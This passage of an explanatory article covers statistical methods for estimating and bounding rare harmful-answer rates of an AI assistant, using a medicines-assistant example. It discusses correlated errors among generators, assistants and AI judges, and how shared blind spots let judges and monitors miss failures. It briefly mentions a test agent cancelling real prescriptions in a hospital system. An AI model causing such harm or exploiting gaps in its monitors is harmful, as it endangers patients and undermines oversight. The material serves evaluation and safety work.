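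When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures, however efficiently the evaluator samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can affect their results. They tested only single answers, not longer conversations like those the medicines assistant has.

### How much the new estimators save

Yang and colleagues report much larger savings on much rarer events. They estimated how often two small language models would use a particular word in a passage of up to 50 tokens. They chose this artificial task because they could check the answers. For each passage, they added up the model's probability of writing the word next at each step, up to the word's first appearance. The average of these sums over many passages gives an accurate reference value even if the word never appears.

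For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling needed, including the computing used to train the proposal. In one comparison, about 1,100 samples replaced 92 million ordinary samples. Estimates only had to be within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. With 128 samples, the error at that same 95% level averaged a factor of about 15, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million could mean a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 150 million.

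For more common events, the method can use more computation than it saves. One event required three common words to appear in a given order and had a probability of about 1 in 390. The method needed 96 samples instead of 1,156, but training the proposal meant that the whole procedure took roughly 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. A company with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 may do better to generate more answers from the assistant itself. Yang and colleagues also found smaller gains when the event required several words in any order, which gives a proposal more ways to miss part of the event, and harmful advice can take many more forms than a few words in any order.

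The choice of error measure can make a useless estimator look good. Many researchers use the average squared relative error, which is exactly 1 for an estimator that always returns zero. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million, direct sampling with 64,000 answers has an error of about 1,560, because it occasionally finds the event and then greatly overestimates its frequency. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

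Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily the measure penalises underestimates. They studied rare inputs drawn from eight specified distributions, which let them calculate the importance-sampling weights. The event was a small model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next, and the reference values came from about four billion random inputs. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest events and returned zero. An older method that uses the model's internal activity tended to overestimate, while Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased but more erratic. Their method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older method did better when underestimates counted much more.

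A safety team may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate failure rates. But that tendency doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and it may not hold for a different model or kind of failure.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the tested model itself instead of a proposal distribution. Their method starts many answers and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that they still add up to one. For example, a partial answer with a weight of 1/1,000 might become ten copies with weights of 1/10,000. If two of the copies end in failure, they add 2/10,000 to the estimated failure rate. Copying the wrong answers makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

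In the main comparison, where the failure rate was about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Two versions were less efficient than ordinary sampling, including one that grouped partial answers at random and returned zero in 91% of runs. Even for the best version, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average estimate.

This method has a clearer advantage when evaluators change their definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused answers they had already collected. Two methods designed around the original threshold had given estimates within 8% of the reference value, but at the lowest new threshold their estimates were about 60% too low. This method's estimates were within 15%. The medicines company could face the same problem if its pharmacists later decided to count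 a missing warning as a harmful answer. A proposal built to produce wrong doses might contain few examples of missing warnings.

### Bounds that are certain for one question

All the estimates so far could be wrong because of an unlucky sample. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer that has no sampling uncertainty. They search for distinct harmful answers to a fixed question and add up the model's exact probabilities of giving them. If three such answers have probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 in a million, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 7 in a million. The bound is still valid if the search misses some harmful answers, though it will be further below the true probability.

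In one experiment with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the probability of harmful output was about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful output, and its 95% interval ran from zero to about 5%.

The lower bound can disprove a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to that question, but it can't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. A lower bound of 4 in 10 million is compatible with the medicines company's tolerance. The bound is certain only for the definition of harm used, which in most of these experiments was a list of keywords.

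*BEAVER* also provides upper bounds that hold with certainty. The bounds on the probability of failure start at 0% and 100%. Each failing answer raises the lower bound by that answer's probability, and each acceptable answer reduces the upper bound by its own. The bounds are valid whenever the evaluator stops. To show that at most 1 answer in 1,000 fails, though, the search must find acceptable answers with a total probability of at least 99.9%. That may be practical when the model has to choose from a short list. But if each full-length answer about a medicine has a probability of one in a million, checking 1,000 of them covers only 0.1% of the total probability.

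### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A company also has to consider questions outside its test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from a much larger number of questions. For each test question, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer from one with a 1 in a billion chance, even if neither has yet produced one.

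The method then examines how the highest probabilities increase with the number of questions. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −log(−log p), and assume that for the riskiest questions

log(share of questions with a score above s) = a × s + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger numbers of questions. Using a straight line means making an assumption about the *tail*, the extreme end of the distribution. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which is one of the three.

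Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 questions, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 10,000 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 1 in 1,000. Then −log p is 9.21 at the first threshold and 6.91 at the second, a fall of a quarter. Under the assumption, −log p falls by another quarter each time the number of questions increases tenfold.

| Number of questions | Forecast probability for the riskiest question |
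|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few questions at the top. If the top 0.1% began at 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for a million questions would fall from 5.4% to 1.4%.

Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the questions, as well as the chance of failure on the riskiest one. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

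Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The questions sought dangerous chemical or biological information, and in most tests the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would give one particular harmful reply. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. But their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of those misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average difference between the predicted and correct probabilities was under two percentage points.

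In a smaller test with more realistic answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding. No forecast had a confidence interval, so a company would have no upper bound to compare with its tolerance.

The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions, but checking this would require answers to billions of questions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that evaluating how well a model extrapolates is extremely difficult in practice.

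The straight line can also fail within the tested range if a few questions are unlike the rest. Suppose 1 user in 5,000 asks a kind of question that the assistant answers harmfully half the time. A random sample of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and the ten highest scores in such a sample may show no sign that they exist. In a month with a million conversations, the assistant would give about 100 harmful answers to such questions.

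Finally, the forecast assumes that the test questions and later questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this condition by having a language model write all the questions and then splitting them at random. Their error rates therefore leave out any generator gap. They suggest using questions from past use or a small public trial, and acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model may change their questions in response to its answers. The medicines company could apply the method to real questions after a limited release. If it used its synthetic conversations instead, the forecast would apply only to a million conversations written by the same generator.

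Extrapolation can be safer than importance sampling for testing systems that act in the world. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. A harmful answer about paracetamol does no damage if only a pharmacist reads it, but an agent with access to a working hospital system could cancel real prescriptions during the test. The paper therefore forecasts the worst case from a small set of tasks, and trains agents so that these forecasts become more accurate.

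## Bounding failures that occur together or were never generated

The company could bound its failure rate at 0.1% because its new test used 3,000 separate scenarios. Its original test used 20 variations on each of 150 scenarios, so it supports a much weaker claim, even if pharmacists confirm that all 3,000 answers are safe.

### A clean result from 150 scenarios

The clustered standard error that Miller recommends is zero when no case fails, as is the ordinary one. Without any failures, the evaluator also can't estimate ρ, the correlation between cases from the same scenario, and so has to assume a value or find a bound that holds for every value.

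That bound needs only a little algebra. If the assistant's failure rate is f, a scenario with 20 variations contains 20f failures on average. No scenario can contain more than 20, so at least a share f of scenarios must contain one or more. The chance that all 20 variations pass is therefore at most 1 − f, and the chance that 150 independent scenarios are all clean is at most (1 − f)¹⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

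f = 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 2.0%.

This is 20 times the bound for independent conversations, and it would allow 20,000 harmful answers a month. In the worst case, the assistant fails on either all the variations of a scenario or none of them, so the other 19 variations add no information. Real assistants may come close to this. Suppose one always fails on 1% of scenarios because it lacks information about certain drug interactions. A test with 150 scenarios has a 22% chance of including none of those scenarios, while a test with 3,000 separate scenarios is practically certain to include some.

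For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the evaluator can divide 3 by the effective sample size.

| Correlation within scenarios (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 2,521 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 1,034 | 0.29% |
| 0.5 | 286 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 150 | 2.0% |

The middle rows are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the chance of a clean result. Their bounds tend to be too high. If failure rates across scenarios follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, the bound for a ρ of 0.1 is about 0.18%.

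A value of ρ borrowed from a more common fault, such as missing warnings, may be too low, because harmful answers may cluster more within scenarios. Whether the assistant gives a warning may depend on how the user asks, but not knowing about an interaction affects every conversation about those two drugs. For a safety claim, it is better to accept the 2.0% bound or test more scenarios than to borrow ρ. If 2,995 scenarios produce no harmful answers, the bound is 0.1% whatever the correlation, even with only one conversation per scenario.

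The same reasoning gives very weak bounds when there are few clusters. If the company treats its five generators as a random sample of all possible generators, five clean results show only that the average failure rate across generators is below 45%.

### Kinds of failure the test never produced

A test may also leave out whole kinds of question. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates the share of the generator's output that belongs to these missing kinds. The evaluator counts the kinds that appeared exactly once and divides by the number of cases. If pharmacists sort 3,000 conversations by topic and find 60 topics with a single conversation each, then about 2% (60/3,000) of the generator's output covers topics that the test missed.

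This is because, if the 3,000 conversations were shuffled, each would be equally likely to come last. The last one would introduce a new topic only if it were one of the 60 whose topic appears once, which has a 2% chance. The chance that the next conversation will be about a new topic is nearly the same.

The rule of three still holds despite the missing topics. The assistant's faults don't depend on which topics a random sample omits, so they are unlikely to lie only in the omitted 2%. But if developers used those same conversations to fix the assistant, the remaining faults would be concentrated in topics missing from the test. The company would then need a fresh set of conversations to apply the rule of three.

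The missing 2% could be hundreds of tiny topics or one large one. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, therefore bound the most common category that a sample missed. They record which categories appear in each case, which suits failures because one conversation may contain several types or none. A type that occurs in a share p of cases has a chance of about e⁻ⁿᵖ of being absent from n cases. With M possible types, the chance that any type at least this common is absent is no more than M × e⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this to α, the allowed chance of error, gives

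p = log(M/α)/n.

With 50 possible types of failure, 3,000 independent cases and an α of 5%, every unseen type occurs in at most log(1,000)/3,000, or 0.23%, of cases. Applying the rule of three to each unseen type would give a bound of 0.1%, which is too low, because if 50 types each occurred in 1 case in 1,000, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was absent from the test.

When a test finds no failures of any type, the rule of three bounds their combined rate at 0.1%, so the weaker bound isn't needed. The weaker bound is useful for faults such as missing warnings, when some types have appeared in the test and others haven't.

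The number of possible types makes little difference. With 5,000 types instead of 50, the bound rises only to 0.38%, so the company can safely guess high. It can't simply replace M with the number of unseen types, because it learned that number from the same data. Colombi and colleagues give a valid way to use the data, but they prove that, in general, no valid bound can be much below log(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen types. If 40 of the 50 types had appeared, that would be about 0.18%.

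If the number of types is unknown, the number of cases alone is not enough to compute a bound. Colombi and colleagues instead use the average number of types per case, which requires no list of types. If the 3,000 conversations average 0.05 types of missing warning each, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.22% on the frequency of every unseen type.

All of these bounds apply only to cases the generator can produce. If it never switches languages mid-question, as some users may, the bounds can be correct and still not cover those users.

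### When the generator, the assistant and the judge share a blind spot

The generator may leave out a question for the same reason that the assistant would get it wrong. Suppose the generator, the assistant and the judge were all trained on texts written before doctors discovered that two drugs interact. The generator doesn't write a scenario about the interaction. If a conversation happens to mention both drugs, the assistant says they are safe together and the judge passes the answer.

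Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is now the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If each model is wrong on 10% of false statements, both are wrong on 1% of them when their errors are independent and on 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. Correlation makes a much larger difference, proportionally, when errors are rare. If each model is wrong on 1 in 1,000 false statements, both are wrong on 1 in a million when their errors are independent and on about 300 in a million when ρ is 0.3.

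Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. In the same study, nine judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

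Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. When a key is wrong, two strong models that both answer correctly appear to share a mistake. Such cases make up a growing share of a model's recorded errors as its real errors become rarer.

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By the design-effect formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The comparable figure for people was 5.8. Many of the items were ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. But on another task, where the panel was right 89% of the time, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.5 independent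 ones.

Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions and no two models' errors are correlated. All three could be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the others. The same error rates and pairwise correlations are also possible if exactly two models are wrong on each of three quarters of the questions and none is wrong on the rest, in which case the three never all fail on the same question.

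Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of these models predicted 2.3%. The count is small enough that a few faulty answer keys would change it noticeably.

### Why programs written separately fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied shared failures long before language models existed. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested this idea with 27 students at two universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Each student independently wrote a program to decide whether radar signals show an incoming missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance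 tests and was then right on more than 99% of a million further tests.

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students had not copied from each other, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was at fault. In one case, four students had made the same subtle mistake about comparing angles. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

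Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers who would get input x wrong. Two programmers working separately both get it wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Joint failures are as rare as independence predicts only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough that 10% of programmers get them wrong, and nobody fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so independence predicts that two programmers will both fail on one input in a million, but the actual rate is 1 in 10,000. Language models from different companies could fail together on obscure drug interactions in the same way, even if they had no training data in common.

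*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs written by different companies' agents, or in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of them used the same wrong method to find the smallest circle around three points.

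Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program had produced more than half of all the failures, and voting mainly removed the effect of such outliers. At the 95th percentile, groups of three failed 419 times, compared with 429 for single programs.

### When failures arrive together in use

Correlation also affects how much the number of failures varies from month to month. If the assistant fails in 0.1% of a million monthly conversations, the company should expect 1,000 harmful answers a month. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every month will have between 900 and 1,100.

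Now suppose a manufacturer recalls a children's medicine, and 1% of the month's conversations, or 10,000, are from parents asking how to replace it with adult tablets. If the assistant fails on half of them, it gives about 5,000 extra harmful answers, which puts the month's total roughly 160 standard deviations above the usual number.

An upper bound on the average failure rate doesn't limit the number of failures in the worst month. If an assistant normally gives 500 harmful answers a month and a recall like this happens once every ten years, its long-run average is about 540 a month. That is well within the company's tolerance of 1,000, but it gives about 5,500 in the month of the recall.

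A faulty update can have a similar effect, because every user gets the same assistant. The company handles about 33,000 conversations a day. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the assistant will give about 1,700 harmful answers a day until someone notices.

Even a correlation too small for a test to detect can matter at this scale. If the correlation between any two conversations in the same month is 0.0001, the design effect for a million conversations is 101, and the standard deviation rises from 32 to about 320.

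To prepare for a surge in one kind of question, the company needs a bound for each scenario, which it can calculate from the variations. If they are independent examples of how people might ask about a particular recall, 20 variations without a failure show that the assistant fails on less than 14% of such questions. A surge of 10,000 conversations about that recall would then cause at most about 1,400 harmful answers. A scenario with only one variation gives almost no information about its failure rate.

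If every variation of all 150 scenarios passes, the 14% bound applies to all the scenarios at once, because even one scenario with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every variation. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 passing variations of each scenario, or 4,350 conversations. If some scenarios fail and the company wants a 10% bound for all the others, it needs 76 variations of each, because there may be many bad scenarios, any of which could have passed by luck. These bounds limit the damage from a surge in a scenario they cover, but not in one that nobody thought to include.

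### Other generators, other people and incident reports

Using several generators is the easiest way to reduce shared blind spots, but it only partly works. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When one model wrote all the programs, voting produced less than 30% of the expected gain.

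Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in one comparison of models judging whether statements were true. Choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two models from one family. These figures come from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, not from their written answers. The benefit might be larger for rare errors, because correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures when errors are rare. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the same fall in correlation would reduce joint failures by more than a quarter.

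Contradictions can expose some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The company could show its judge two answers to the same question, one saying that two tablets are safe to take together and the other saying that the combination is dangerous. If the judge passes both, it has missed an error. But if it consistently judges a dangerous combination to be safe, this check won't detect the error.

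People can help because they find different things difficult than AI systems do. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that programs developed by deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided that the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. A pharmacist who has dealt with confused customers for years may think of questions that no generator would write.

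The company could use pharmacists to estimate how much its generators miss. They would write 300 scenarios without seeing the 3,000 synthetic ones, then look for a synthetic match for each. If 30 had no match, the generators would be missing about 10% of what pharmacists think of, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%. Pharmacists have blind spots too, as Knight and Leveson's students did. They know the names of tablets, for instance, so they may also forget the users who describe a tablet by its colour and shape.

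People should also read some of the synthetic cases. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of test items in which a model wrote the wrong answers, some of which were faulty. Four statistical checks of the judges' behavior missed the fault, and the researchers found it only by reading the generated text.

Poison centres and drug regulators collect reports of real medication errors. These reports come from outside the models, and the company could turn each into a scenario with several variations. The company can't estimate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many similar situations ended safely or went unreported. They also describe mistakes made by people, and an assistant may make mistakes that no pharmacist or patient would.

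### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the company gives the assistant to a small share of users and expands only if the results are good. Suppose the real failure rate is 2%, the highest rate compatible with the clean test of 150 scenarios. A full launch would produce 20,000 harmful answers in the first month, while a release to 1% of users would produce 200 in 10,000 conversations. If pharmacists read a random 300 of those conversations, which takes about 15 hours, they are nearly certain to find at least one harmful answer. Checking every answer before it goes out could prevent harm during this stage, but would take 500 hours.

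Real conversations can reveal kinds of cases that the generator missed, even when the assistant answers them correctly. If 2% of users describe a tablet by its appearance, pharmacists who read 200 conversations should see about four such descriptions. They can then have the generator produce 300 more and test the assistant on those.

A small release will still miss rare questions. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a trial that runs from May to July provides little evidence about the questions people ask in flu season.

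The company therefore has to keep monitoring after the full launch. Suppose pharmacists read 100 random conversations a day. During the surge after the recall, the extra failures affect 0.5% of all conversations, so each day's sample has a 39% chance of including one. Finding the first takes about two and a half days on average, and by then the assistant has given about 400 extra harmful answers.

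Tracking topics would be faster. The recall produces more than 300 conversations a day on a subject that hardly anyone asked about before, so a count of topics would show the change on the first day, without anyone labeling the answers. If pharmacists then read ten of those conversations, they would almost certainly find a harmful answer. The company could have the assistant refer all questions about the recall to a pharmacist until developers fixed the fault.
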